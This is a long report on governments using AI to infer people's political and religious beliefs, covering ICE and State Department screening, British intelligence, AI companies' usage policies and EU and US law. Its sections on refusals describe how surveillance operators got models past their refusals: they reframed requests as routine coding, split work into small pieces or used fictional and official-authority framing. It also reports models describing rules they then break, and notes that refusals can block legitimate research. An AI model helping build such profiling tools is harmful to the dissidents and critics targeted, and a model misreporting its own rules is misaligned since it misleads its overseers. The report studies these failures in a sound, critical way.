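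The two kinds of search can share software. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2023) describes a commercial search platform, Giant Oak Search Technology, that served ICE's visa security and counterterrorism units as well as the office that protects its workforce. More recently, ICE bought AI monitoring software from Zignal Labs that the Israeli military and the Pentagon also use, according to *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program* (Schwenk, 2025). The purchase doesn't show which of the software's functions ICE uses or on whom.

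### Finding students to expel

The most direct American attempt to sort people by opinion concerned foreign students. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department was starting a program called "Catch and Revoke". AI would help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, and the department would cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas or other groups the United States designates as terrorist. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 study by the London campaign group Privacy International, describes the AI review as reported, not confirmed. The kind of AI remains unclear, and could have been a keyword filter, a trained classifier or a language model.

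Like a search for dissent, any of these could mistake the topic of a post for the writer's opinion. A student who mourned a relative killed in Gaza would use many of the same words as one who praised the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023.

Court testimony points to a less technical way of choosing targets. Peter Hatch, a senior official in ICE's investigations branch, testified in July 2025 that a team of analysts had reviewed about 5,000 names of people linked to campus protests and written reports on about 200 of them. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles people it accuses of hating Israel, Jews or the United States. Like the Chinese police with their watchlists, the analysts worked from an existing list, which activists had compiled by political view, so they didn't need software to guess anyone's opinion.

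The best-known case involved a signed opinion article. In 2024, Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, and three co-authors urged the university in its student newspaper to divest from companies with ties to Israel. The State Department revoked her visa in March 2025, and masked agents arrested her on the street four days later. Officials accused her of supporting Hamas. The Washington Post later reported that an internal State Department memo, written before the arrest, had found no evidence that she had publicly supported a terrorist organisation. A federal judge ordered her release in May.

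### Vetting people before they arrive

Since 2019, most applicants for US visas have had to list the social media accounts they used in the previous five years. In June 2025, the State Department told consular officers to examine the online presence of all student and exchange applicants, and told the applicants to make their profiles public. The officers were to look for hostility towards US citizens, culture, government, institutions or founding principles, as well as support for terrorism. In December 2025, the department extended the checks to skilled workers on H-1B visas and their families.

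Officers make these judgements, and the department hasn't described any automated scoring. But the standard is so broad that software could do little to make the judgements reliable. Two officers could read the same joke about the American healthcare system and disagree about whether it showed hostility to American institutions. An applicant without social media accounts may also arouse suspicion.

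DHS has proposed collecting account names from people already in the country who apply for benefits such as permanent residence. It says this would help verify identities and detect threats. In 2021, the White House budget office rejected an earlier version because DHS had not shown that collecting these names was useful in practice, and it required any similar proposal to show this. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute in New York, objected that the new proposal gave even less justification than the old one, stated its reasons without supporting them, and appeared designed to target constitutionally protected speech.

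Other official evidence suggests that the vetting is not very useful. In 2017, the DHS inspector general found that the department had run trials of social media screening without criteria for measuring whether they worked. In 2023, the New York Times reported on government documents indicating that the social media account names collected on visa forms had done little to help screen for terrorism. The vetting may still succeed occasionally, but the government has had years to publish a convincing evaluation and has not done so.

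In 2017, ICE sought software that would automatically predict whether a visa applicant would become a positively contributing member of society or was likely to commit terrorism. Fifty-four computer scientists and other experts wrote that no computational method could reliably measure such things, and that trying would produce inaccurate and biased results. ICE dropped the automated predictions in 2018 and decided to hire people for the work. Today's language models would readily make such predictions, but the lack of ground truth, which was part of the experts' objection, is still as serious a problem.

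### What the courts have decided

After a trial in September 2025, William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that officials had deliberately targeted noncitizens for expulsion because of their pro-Palestinian speech, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association had brought the case. Young held that the amendment protects noncitizens who are lawfully in the country as fully as it protects citizens. In January 2026, he limited the remedy to noncitizen members of the two associations. The administration disputes the ruling, which does not bind other judges because it came from a trial court.

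Young's reasoning concerned why officials chose these people, so it should apply whether the names came from a website, an informer or a language model. A more accurate model would not have fixed the violation, because supporting a cause in words is generally protected speech, and correctly guessing that a student holds an unpopular opinion does not justify deportation.

In October 2025, the United Auto Workers and two other unions sued the State Department and DHS in New York over what they call viewpoint-based surveillance of noncitizens' social media, carried out with AI and other automated tools. If the case reaches discovery, the unions could demand internal records that might show what software the agencies use.

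There is less case law on ICE's monitoring of criticism of itself. A lawsuit in 2026 challenged the monitoring on First Amendment grounds, and by April DHS and ICE faced another over subpoenas to identify users. Early in the year, DHS withdrew some of these subpoenas after users challenged them, so judges never ruled on those. In the December reporting, legal experts still spoke of potential violations, which suggests no court had settled the question.

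Another lawsuit, by the League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, concerns how DHS pools personal data. Kiowa County Press' *How ICE's plan to monitor social media 24/7 threatens privacy* cites the lawsuit as a sign that oversight will lag far behind the technology.

### British intelligence agencies

Privacy International investigated how intelligence agencies use AI, with Britain as its main example. It concludes that they appear to use AI to process vast amounts of public and private data, and that the tools can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict movements, and identify targets. These conclusions are tentative because the agencies work in secret and are exempt from many of the AI rules that bind other parts of government, so the group had to rely on leaked documents, vague procurement notices and public statements.

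Some of the evidence shows only that British intelligence agencies have the means to screen online speech. In 2021, the Financial Times reported that the government had hired Amazon Web Services to host data for these agencies. In July 2025, the government allocated £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in technology with both civilian and security uses, which may include AI. This spending could be for screening the public's political opinions, but it could also be for translating intercepted messages or detecting cyberattacks.

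In 2024, the then heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, wrote that their agencies used AI for tasks ranging from "summarisation to ideation" to finding key information in large amounts of data. Summarising and suggesting ideas are common uses of language models, so the agencies almost certainly had them by then. An analyst who can ask a model to summarise a person's messages can also ask it what that person believes, but there is no public evidence that British analysts do this.

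A British police unit, created in 2025 after riots the previous summer, also scans public posts about immigration for signs of unrest. The government says this helps police anticipate disorder, while critics see it as policing opinion. Published accounts describe a search by topic and do not show that the unit sorts individuals by belief.

### Which methods are proven?

| Program | Keyword search | Sentiment scoring | Inference by a language model |
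|---|---|---|---|
| ICE monitoring of criticism and threats | Documented | Required by ICE; use unconfirmed | No public evidence |
| "Catch and Revoke" | Unknown | Unknown | "AI" reported; type unknown |
| Vetting of visa applicants | Unknown; officers read profiles | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| British intelligence agencies | Not disclosed | Considered likely by Privacy International | Models in use; belief inference not shown |

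The intelligence agencies publish almost nothing, so a lack of public evidence is less reassuring about them than about ICE, which has to publish contracts and privacy assessments. Even ICE's documents may be out of date, since Amivero could have changed its tools after winning the contract.

### What is known about wrong flags

None of these agencies has published an error rate for its screening of speech, but Hatch's testimony provides a rough substitute for one program. His team reviewed 5,000 people, and about 4% of them became the subject of a report. By the government's own standards, the other 96% did not merit one. The team had checked them because an anonymous website listed them. Even a report did not prove wrongdoing, and Young's ruling implies that many of the people the government pursued had merely expressed an opinion.

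Like a search for dissidents, ICE's search for threats is difficult because the cases it looks for are rare. Suppose the contractor's software scans a million negative posts about ICE, 100 of which contain a real threat. If it caught 90% of the threats and wrongly flagged 1% of the other posts, it would flag 90 threats and 9,999 harmless posts. Fifteen analysts spending a minute on each post could read them all in less than two days, so the system would be workable. The risk to a harmless critic would then depend mainly on the analysts' judgement and on what they were ordered to look for.

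In another program, ICE acted on database matches without checking them properly. In spring 2025, it ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a criminal records database and got roughly 6,400 matches. It then terminated thousands of students' records in the system that tracks their legal status. Some had only a dismissed charge or a traffic offence. ICE restored the records after dozens of judges ruled against the government. The search did not involve speech, and it was far easier than judging a person's opinions, because a criminal record can be looked up.

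Those students discovered the mistake because they lost their status and could sue. Someone a contractor wrongly lists as a threat may never find out, because ICE doesn't directly notify people whose posts it collects. In the undated draft of its requirements, ICE asked for statistics on negative references, threats by type and the number of posts supplied each day, but not on flagged posts that turned out to be harmless.

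## What do AI companies forbid, and how often do models refuse?

An ICE contractor who pasted a critic's posts into ChatGPT and asked what the critic believed would break OpenAI's rules, unless OpenAI had approved the work. ChatGPT might answer anyway. A usage policy sets conditions for customers, and companies enforce it mainly by closing accounts. Refusals come from the model's training or from a filter, so a model can answer requests that the policy forbids, and it can also refuse some that are allowed.

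### What the policies forbid

OpenAI has the most explicit rule. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to evaluate or classify individuals by their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data", which includes "inferring sensitive attributes". OpenAI doesn't list those attributes, but most legal definitions of sensitive data include religion and political opinions, so the rule almost certainly covers inferring either. Read literally, it would also stop anyone from repeating Lee and colleagues' study on an OpenAI model, because that study used GPT-4o to assign a party to about 5,500 people.

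Anthropic's *Usage Policy* focuses on what customers do with information about people. The version that took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, forbids monitoring a person's "online activities, communications, or associations" without consent. It also forbids suggesting whom the police should investigate and compiling dossiers to "harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". It names political opinions and religious beliefs only in a clause about biometric data, such as photographs of faces. Guessing a stranger's politics from a post therefore breaks the policy only if it is part of a forbidden activity.

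Anthropic is stricter about agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits using them to build profiles of people from protected attributes or sensitive characteristics. Anthropic also interprets its general rules broadly. When it banned the account that was sorting Iranians for S2T, it cited its prohibition on profiling and scoring activists, journalists and political dissidents, although most of the people in those batches probably belonged to none of these groups.

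Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no clause on inferring beliefs. The nearest rule forbids content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent", but sorting a batch of strangers' posts by belief once may not count as tracking. Google also forbids using personal data without "legally-required consent", so whether that rule applies depends on local law.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers downloadable models, forbids inferring private or sensitive information about individuals without a legal right to do so. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* has a similar clause about the consents that the law requires. A security service whose national law lets it profile citizens could argue that it complies, so the clause is weakest in the countries where misuse is most likely. The blog Somantix Ledger reports that Meta has cut six prohibitions from the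 worldwide terms for its own assistant, including one on classifying people by social behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unfavourable treatment.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which does not restrict what people use the software for. So the provincial police teams that reportedly experimented with R1 would not have broken the licence. DeepSeek's separate terms for its own chatbot do not apply to people who download the model and run it themselves.

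Applied to three invented requests, the wording gives quite different results.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Llama (Meta) | R1 (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a stranger's party from their posts, out of curiosity | Forbidden | Not clearly forbidden | Not clearly forbidden | Depends on local law | Allowed |
| Estimate the share of conservatives among 10,000 anonymised users | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
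| List a government's critics for the police | Forbidden without approval | Forbidden without a special contract | Forbidden if it involves monitoring | Depends on local law | Allowed |

It is unclear whether OpenAI's rules forbid the second request, because the model would have to classify each user before anyone could count them, and OpenAI makes no exception for aggregated results. Anthropic exempts both aggregated results and journalism, provided that neither serves a prohibited purpose.

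### Exceptions for governments

The companies that forbid the most also reserve the right to make exceptions. OpenAI requires police, intelligence and national security customers to get its approval, and may exempt particular partners from some of its restrictions. Under its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI will not support domestic use of its tools to "infer sensitive traits about identifiable people" and then use those traits to disadvantage them. It also rules out retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights.

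These limits are looser than the rule for the public. An ordinary customer may not infer a person's political beliefs at all, whereas an approved agency breaks the principle only by using those beliefs against the person. An agency could infer the politics of everyone at a demonstration and say it wanted the results only to plan crowd control. The principle also protects only people within the government's own jurisdiction, so it doesn't stop a government from profiling exiles who live abroad.

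OpenAI expects its decisions about individual projects to form a body of "case law". It promises to share these precedents within the company, subject to legal and security obligations, but doesn't promise to publish them, so outsiders may never learn what it counts as a disadvantage.

Anthropic may sign contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities", if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Its public policy doesn't show what any particular agency has negotiated. Meta invites government agencies and researchers to apply for exceptions to Llama's prohibited uses, and decides case by case. Google allows exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. Most security agencies would say their uses meet that test.

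Anthropic has lost government business because of its limits. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* cites a report that US law enforcement agencies felt stifled by the company's surveillance rules. Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed in early 2026 because, the company said, it could not get bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons into the contract (The Intercept, 2026). President Trump ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months.

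OpenAI then made its own deal, and its *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists a ban on mass domestic surveillance as one of three red lines. Critics quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) objected that the contract relies on existing laws and department policies, which the government can change. Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, pointed to Executive Order 12333, which lets agencies collect communications abroad and keep Americans' communications gathered in the process.

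The main question in this dispute is whether a company's limit forbids anything that the law does not. If "surveillance" means only unlawful surveillance, the limit adds nothing. OpenAI's later principles are better on this point, because their clause on sensitive traits applies even where the inference is legal. OpenAI says the principles cover its existing work for the Department of War. To enforce the clause, the company would still need to find out that an agency had used an inferred trait against someone, and it admits that it may have limited visibility into highly sensitive work.

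### Tests with openly harmful requests

*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) contains 585 prompts about political harms such as propaganda, censorship and war crimes. Its 98 surveillance prompts include a request to design AI systems that use fake online personas to infiltrate political groups. The researchers sent the prompts to eight models and graded the answers with two automatic tools. HarmBench checks whether an answer does what the prompt asked, and StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. The table gives the surveillance results, with average StrongREJECT scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

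| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled (HarmBench) | Average harm score (StrongREJECT) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 22 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 22% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 24 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31% | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 37 |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 40 |

The two tools rank the models in nearly the same order, and the three commercial models refused most often. The other five are open-weight models small enough to run on a good desktop computer. Llama 3.1 8B, the model most often named in the code for the Qianyue monitoring tool, fulfilled a quarter of the requests when nobody tried to bypass its training. When the researchers altered the parameters of open-weight models, nearly all the harmful requests succeeded.

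Pandey and colleagues also give each model a combined score, but it is hard to interpret. Mistral's combined score on HarmBench is 27.7%, which can't be an average of its category scores because the lowest of those is 28.2%. The category scores are more useful, though they describe models from 2025 and earlier and may not hold for current ones.

The prompts are also the easiest kind to refuse. The researchers wanted every fulfilled request to count as a failure, so they left out any prompt that could plausibly have an innocent purpose. They would have left out a request to label 25 posts by political leaning.

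### Tests with requests that look ordinary

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026), a study from Simon Fraser University in Canada, included many requests of the kind that Pandey and colleagues left out. Hussain gave 110 prompts to the free web version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. Half stated a surveillance task in plain language, and the other half used adversarial framing, such as a fictional setting or a claim of official authority.

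ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the 55 plain requests. When Hussain retried the other 22 with a fixed opening text meant to weaken refusals, 8 succeeded. Of the 55 adversarial prompts, 40 succeeded. The two sets covered different tasks, so the gap between 33 and 40 doesn't measure how much the adversarial framing helped.

Two of the study's seven categories come close to belief inference. ChatGPT gave guidance for 12 of the 17 prompts on targeting individuals, counting plain and adversarial prompts together. These included requests to work out a home address from posts, predict who would join a protest and classify people's ideology. Of the 16 prompts on inferring private attributes, such as health, immigration status and political belief, 11 succeeded. Hussain doesn't report a separate figure for political belief.

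In response to one plain request about large-scale political profiling, ChatGPT described which features of a person's writing to analyse and what kind of classifier to train, but declined to provide a working script. The refusal offered very little protection, since an operator can give the posts directly to a language model instead.

In another answer, ChatGPT said it couldn't help identify or suppress political dissidents, then described how a surveillance system would combine camera footage, phone records and social media posts to find a protest's organisers. In a few other cases, the model refused but included working code for a narrower version of the tool. Both automatic graders used for SocialHarmBench rated those answers as mostly harmless. Published refusal rates that depend on such graders may therefore be too high, at least for models that refuse and help in the same reply.

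Hussain developed the prompts by trial and error against ChatGPT, so the figure of 33 out of 55 describes this set of prompts, not surveillance requests in general. Each prompt ran once, and the plain ones asked for a single paragraph. One person judged the answers, though two language models agreed with those judgements between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time. OpenAI doesn't disclose which model answers logged-out users. The study also didn't compare ChatGPT with an ordinary web search, which might have turned up much of the same information.

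Some of the tasks were also unobjectionable. Hussain's surveillance tasks included a request for code to find a matching face in a folder of images and a request for advice on monitoring the drivers of a company's vehicles. Many people would want ChatGPT to answer both, so part of the 60% reflects its usefulness.

The HarmBench grader allows a rough comparison between the two studies. By its scoring, ChatGPT did what the prompt asked for 57.4% of Hussain's plain requests, and GPT-4o did so for 16% of the surveillance prompts in SocialHarmBench. The systems differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Hussain's requests often read like routine technical questions.

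Unlike these two studies, the accuracy studies gave models a person's posts and asked what the person believed, and some models answered much more often than others. GPT-4o rarely declined in Lee and colleagues' study, while GPT-4o Mini refused to guess about most of the YouGov panel's posts. Both are OpenAI models, so the strictness of a company's policy doesn't predict whether a model will answer. Some of the refusals may have had nothing to do with privacy, because one short post may not contain enough information to infer a person's beliefs.

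### Asking a model about its own rules

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether models can accurately report what they refuse. It asked four models to describe their policies in 45 categories of harm, then measured the share of test prompts from those categories on which each model followed its stated rule.

The reasoning model o4-mini scored 0.80, GPT-4.1 0.55, DeepSeek-V3.1 0.29 and Llama-3.3-70B 0.25. DeepSeek and Llama had stated policies of always refusing in more than three-quarters of the categories, and most of their errors were answers to prompts that those policies covered. The o4-mini score excludes the 13 categories in which it gave no clear policy.

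Rewording the harmful prompts made the models refuse less often. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original prompts but only 23% of the reworded versions, and even o4-mini's refusal rate fell from 94% to 75%. Part of the drop may come from the grading, because its first stage counted any substantial answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, which could include confused answers. The scores cover harms of all kinds rather than surveillance in particular, but they are still a good reason to ignore a chatbot's assurance that it would never profile anyone.

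### What Claude refused in real operations

Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from the Iranian state-linked units that Anthropic caught, but Anthropic's safeguards did not stop many of their requests for surveillance software. Those tools could do people in Iran more harm than a written profile.

A different Iranian operator was building malware and fake login pages to use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. It refused less consistently after the operator split the work across later sessions into small pieces that each looked like ordinary web development.

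A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards and can write a dossier on any phone number. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the dossier component and its records changed so that they no longer expired. Few programming requests reveal their purpose so clearly, yet Anthropic mentions no refusal.

Claude refused the Chinese police academy student at first but complied on a later attempt, and Anthropic doesn't say what changed between the two requests. In another of the three linked Chinese cases, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. Anthropic says it is using these failures to improve its safeguards and train its models.

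Claude declined to help with covert interrogation or to create fake personas on a large scale for the operator recruiting among Uyghur fighters in Syria, but it still helped with the profiling and the messages. Anthropic reports no refusal in the S2T case.

Claude was much more likely to refuse when a request named the harm than when the same work was presented as a programming task, a translation or a form to fill in. Hussain found the same with ChatGPT. These cases can't be used to estimate a refusal rate. Anthropic's published cases probably overrepresent those where Claude failed to refuse, because an operator who gave up after a refusal would have left little to investigate.

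### Why a refusal rule is hard to write

Lee and colleagues and the S2T operator gave their models much the same task: read people's posts and return a political label with a confidence rating. A political scientist and a police officer could send exactly the same prompt and differ only in how they used the answers, and the model would have no information about that use.

Asking users their purpose helps only if they answer honestly, since a police officer can claim to be a political scientist. That claim may well work because, according to GPT-4.1's own descriptions, its rules depend on context and framing in 71% of Mittal's categories.

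Malicious users are also rare, so a company trying to block them has the same problem as police trying to identify dissidents, which is that most of the people flagged will be innocent. Suppose that 100,000 people a month ask a model to label posts by political leaning, and 100 of them work for agencies that will misuse the answers. A filter that refused 90% of the agencies' staff and 5% of everyone else would stop 90 malicious users and 4,995 people with harmless purposes. However, a company can accept a much higher share of mistakes than police should, because making a student lose an hour is far less harmful than wrongly listing someone as a dissident, who may then lose their freedom.

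### Where to draw the line

The simplest rule is for models to refuse to guess any individual's politics or religion. This matches OpenAI's written policy and requires no judgement about the user. But it would block audits of which people the models misjudge, and it would stop people from checking what a stranger could learn from their own posts. Operators could also get around the rule by asking about a writer's tone towards the government, and refusing those requests too would block much ordinary research on public opinion.

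A narrower rule would apply only to identifiable private individuals. It would allow research on anonymised text and let voters ask where a senator stands. But it is easy to evade, because the S2T operator didn't need to tell Claude who anyone was. A short program can replace account names with numbers, send the posts, and match the answers to the names afterwards.

Refusing requests that reveal a coercive purpose hinders researchers the least, and it would catch more operators than one might expect. One operator had Claude play a "senior emergency public opinion analyst" serving the Chinese government, and others supplied templates with a heading for exploitable weaknesses. Operators could learn to leave such language out, but they would then have to translate neutral answers into their agency's categories themselves, so the model would save them less labour.

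Limits on volume would not reliably separate surveillance from research, because the two can be of similar size. Lee and colleagues classified about 68,000 texts, and the Iranian security unit analysed 155,216 tweets. The contractor scoring foreign news for Chinese officials needed only 15 to 30 articles a day, and the police academy student sorted ten people with a single prompt. A limit low enough to stop those two would also stop almost everyone else.

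Companies can instead watch what an account does over time. An investigator reviewing weeks of activity may notice a database with entries for beliefs and national ID numbers, even if each request looked harmless on its own. Companies can also warn each other. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an operator mass-producing political posts in Kenya.

However, account monitoring usually catches misuse only after the damage has begun. Banning the consultant in Mali did not shut down the platform, which runs on local models. Monitoring also requires a company to examine its customers' conversations, including those of dissidents and the people who study them. An exile who collects posts by Iranian security officials, with names and affiliations, might look much like an operator.

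Refusing requests that have an evident harmful purpose and monitoring accounts seem to work best together. Refusals stop careless operators immediately with little effect on other users, and monitoring may find the careful ones. It is also worth refusing requests to infer the sensitive beliefs of a list of named private people, whatever the stated purpose, because few legitimate studies need a model to see the names.

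### The cost to research

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* describes a 2025 change that narrowed its restrictions on political content to allow legitimate research and debate but kept its limits on surveillance and profiling. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* lets campaigns summarise polls and analyse trends but forbids them to work out which voter should receive which message. It also repeats the ban on inferring sensitive attributes, so a campaign may not guess the party of each person on its mailing list.

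When a model refuses, researchers can switch to one that answers, as operators do. The published accuracy figures then cover only the models that answered, which makes them less useful as evidence. Researchers who can't afford the computers to run a large open-weight model have fewer alternatives.

Giving verified researchers access might be a better solution. Anthropic already lets approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences work with adjusted safeguards. A similar programme for social scientists could require ethical approval, consent from the people whose posts they use, and a plan for deleting the data. It would probably exclude many freelance journalists and independent scholars. Proof of an academic affiliation would not be enough, since the Chinese student who drew up the list of citizens to control was studying at a police academy.

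OpenAI also forbids "unsolicited safety testing", so an outsider who sends ChatGPT surveillance requests to see whether it refuses may be breaking its policy. Hussain urges companies to support regular independent audits, with enough access to run them properly, and to disclose which model version the public is using. Until OpenAI discloses the version, anyone who repeats Hussain's test and gets a different result will not know whether the model changed or its answers vary between attempts.

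## What protection do the law and anonymising tools give?

AI companies cannot enforce their rules once an operator runs a model on its own computers. Anthropic banned the consultant in Mali who had built Lakana 360, a platform for state intelligence, but the ban did not affect the platform because it runs on local models.

Lakana 360 collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three of Mali's national mobile networks. It recognises people by voice when they switch SIM cards, matches them against the national biometric registry, and guesses who has met in secret. It does not infer beliefs from posts, but it flags people who use encryption or a VPN. VPN use is a crude sign that someone has something to hide, since people also use VPNs for ordinary reasons such as watching foreign football.

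Malian law requires a court order to disclose some surveillance records, but the consultant designed the platform to get round that requirement. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. A legal limit protects people only if someone outside the agency can discover a breach and act on it, as regulators and courts in Europe and the United States sometimes can.

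### Does a guess count as sensitive data in Europe?

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to process data "revealing" a person's political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, ethnic origin or trade union membership, unless a listed exception applies. The same rule covers data about health and sexual orientation. The maximum fine for breaking it is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

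Whether Article 9 covers a guess depends on the meaning of "revealing". The CJEU, the EU's highest court, interpreted the word in August 2022 in case C-184/20. Lithuania's official ethics commission had been publishing declarations of interests online, some of which named the declarant's spouse or partner. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but a reader can usually deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. The court held that Article 9 applies to data that reveal something sensitive "indirectly, following an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing", as quoted in Practical Privacy's *Special category edition*.

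The Lithuanian judges had also asked about political opinions and union membership, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, though the ruling's reasoning concentrated on sexual orientation. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* interprets the ruling as covering every category in Article 9, including political views and religion. This is the natural reading, because the same word governs political opinions and beliefs. A language model that labels someone "Democratic" from their comments about cars is making a deduction.

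The ruling does not settle how clearly a text must point to a belief before it counts as sensitive. If it were enough that somebody could guess a belief from the text, nearly every comment on the internet would count, and forums could host them only by relying on an exception. The law is much clearer for an organisation that deliberately labels people by their beliefs.

In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the same court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. It therefore protects a person whom a model wrongly labels a Muslim or a communist, and an operator can't defend itself by showing that its classifier is inaccurate.

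The exceptions include explicit consent, research with safeguards, and substantial public interest under a specific law. The most important one for online text covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". It applies to a post saying that the writer is voting Green, but not to a political opinion that a model infers from a complaint about a car's battery. In 2024, the court also ruled that a public remark by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems about his sexual orientation did not entitle Meta to use other data about it for personalised advertising.

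### Police, spies and the AI Act

The GDPR applies to a marketing firm that sorts Germans by party. Police investigating crime come under a separate 2016 directive, which lets them process data on political opinions and religion only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. Intelligence agencies have more freedom still, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that EU law does apply when a government makes a telecoms company keep or hand over data for security purposes, but that ruling doesn't cover an agency that collects public posts itself. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply to such an agency, but they are harder to enforce when its work is secret.

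Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, race, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover inferences from the meaning of what someone writes, because the Act defines biometric data as data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as an image of a face or a fingerprint. It would probably cover a program that guessed someone's politics from the rhythm of their typing, which is a behavioural characteristic.

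Even for biometric data, the ban lets police categorise it for law enforcement. The Act also doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The Act also forbids "social scoring", and this ban can apply to ratings based on text. Social scoring means rating people over time by their behaviour or by known or predicted personal characteristics, and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. A city might well break this rule if it refused housing to tenants whose posts a model rated as hostile, but it might not if it only kept the ratings on file.

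### What did the digital omnibus change?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, known as the digital omnibus. The part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It adds two bans to the AI Act, neither of which concerns beliefs. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, describes the bans as covering AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material.

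The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force, so the biometric ban still stands. However, they postponed the Act's duties on many "high-risk" systems, including requirements on documentation, testing and human oversight, by 16 months to December 2027. The high-risk category includes AI that police use to profile people in criminal investigations, whether it analyses faces or text.

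The part on data protection nearly removed the protection that C-184/20 had given. A draft leaked before publication limited sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" a trait about a specific person, and PYMNTS quotes a clause that excluded anything derived by comparison, cross-referencing or deduction. Under that wording, almost all belief inference would have fallen outside Article 9. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that only explicit statements such as "I am Muslim" would have stayed protected.

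The Commission dropped the change to the GDPR's definition of sensitive data from its final proposal (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). Anu Talus, chair of the EU's data protection board, was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The proposal still contains a new exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system's training data or in the model itself. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, argues that this would weaken protection for both explicit and inferred sensitive data, particularly in large and opaque systems. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the member states' February draft, describes a narrower exception than that criticism suggests. Developers would have to try to keep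 sensitive data out, delete any they found, and, where deletion would take disproportionate effort, prevent the data from being used to produce outputs. The exception would not apply where the purpose requires processing sensitive data, so developers of tools that detect beliefs could not rely on it.

EDRi's worry is better founded for general chatbots, whose developers could keep facts about named people's religion in a model and rely on filters that sometimes fail. But a model guesses a stranger's politics mainly from general associations between words and politics, which the exception hardly affects.

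In October 2026, the member states settled their negotiating position. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they rejected a different Commission proposal, which said data need not count as personal just because somebody could identify the person. Under that wording, a contractor that received posts with the account names replaced by numbers might have argued that the GDPR didn't apply to it, although anyone can often find the author of a public post by searching for its text. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, and final negotiations could not start without one. Until those negotiations finish, the court's interpretation of how the GDPR protects inferred beliefs still applies.

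### The American limit on records of speech

The closest American equivalent is a sentence in the Privacy Act of 1974. It forbids federal agencies from keeping any record "describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment", which protects speech, religion, assembly and petition. Agencies can exempt their databases from many of the Act's rules but not from this one, and contractors who run a records system for an agency must follow it too.

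There are three exceptions. A statute may expressly authorise the record, the person may authorise it, or it may be "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". The last exception weakens the protection most. ICE describes its monitoring of criticism as protecting staff from threats, and would presumably call that law enforcement.

Courts disagree about how long the exception lasts. In 2019, the federal appeals court for the western states ordered the FBI to delete a 2004 memo on the people behind Antiwar.com, a news site, because the bureau did not need it for any ongoing investigation. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., had ruled in 1996 that a record has to be relevant only when the agency collects it. Under that ruling, an agency can keep a mistaken file about someone's opinions for decades.

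The rule also excludes anyone who is not a citizen or permanent resident, including the foreign students whose cases over visa screening reached the courts. It does not bind state or local police. Someone who sues for damages must show that the agency broke the rule intentionally or wilfully. Since a 2012 Supreme Court decision, they must also prove a financial loss, so a critic who was frightened into silence would normally get nothing.

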